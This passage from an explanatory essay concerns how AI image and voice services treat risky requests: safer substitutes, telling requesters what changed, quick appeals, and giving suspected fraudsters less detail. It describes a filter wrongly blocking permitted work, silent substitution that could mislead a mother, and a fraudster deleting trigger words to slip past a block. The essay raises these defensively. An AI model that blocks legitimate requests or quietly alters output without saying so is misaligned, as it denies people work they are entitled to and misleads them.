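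Substitutes are possible in other cases too. The father worried about traffic could have a cartoon fox that learns to look both ways. The charity could film a refugee family who have agreed to appear. If the widower has old recordings of his wife, the service could help him compile them so he hears something she really said. None of these is quite what the requester wanted, and the difference may be large for the widower.

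A service that substitutes a safer image should tell the requester what it changed. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0, which reasons about a request before drawing, to turn improper requests into safe images. In its tests, 6.7% of the images from this mode broke the rules before filtering, compared with 22.0% from the standard mode. This could work well for families, for example by replacing a real daughter with an invented girl. But a mother who received a stranger's face without an explanation might think the model had failed and upload more photos of her daughter to correct it.

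People also need a way to challenge a mistake. OpenAI and Google accept appeals against some enforcement decisions, but a father making a card for tonight's party can't wait a week. For low-risk requests, the service could let him immediately correct an obvious error, such as a filter that misclassifies his adult sister as a teenager, and check a sample of these corrections later.

A service that suspects fraud should explain less about why it blocked a request. If it told the person requesting the brother's voice that the words "don't tell Mum" had triggered the block, a fraudster would delete them and try again. It could say only that the brother needs to verify his voice, and suggest that he send his sister an ordinary recording instead.
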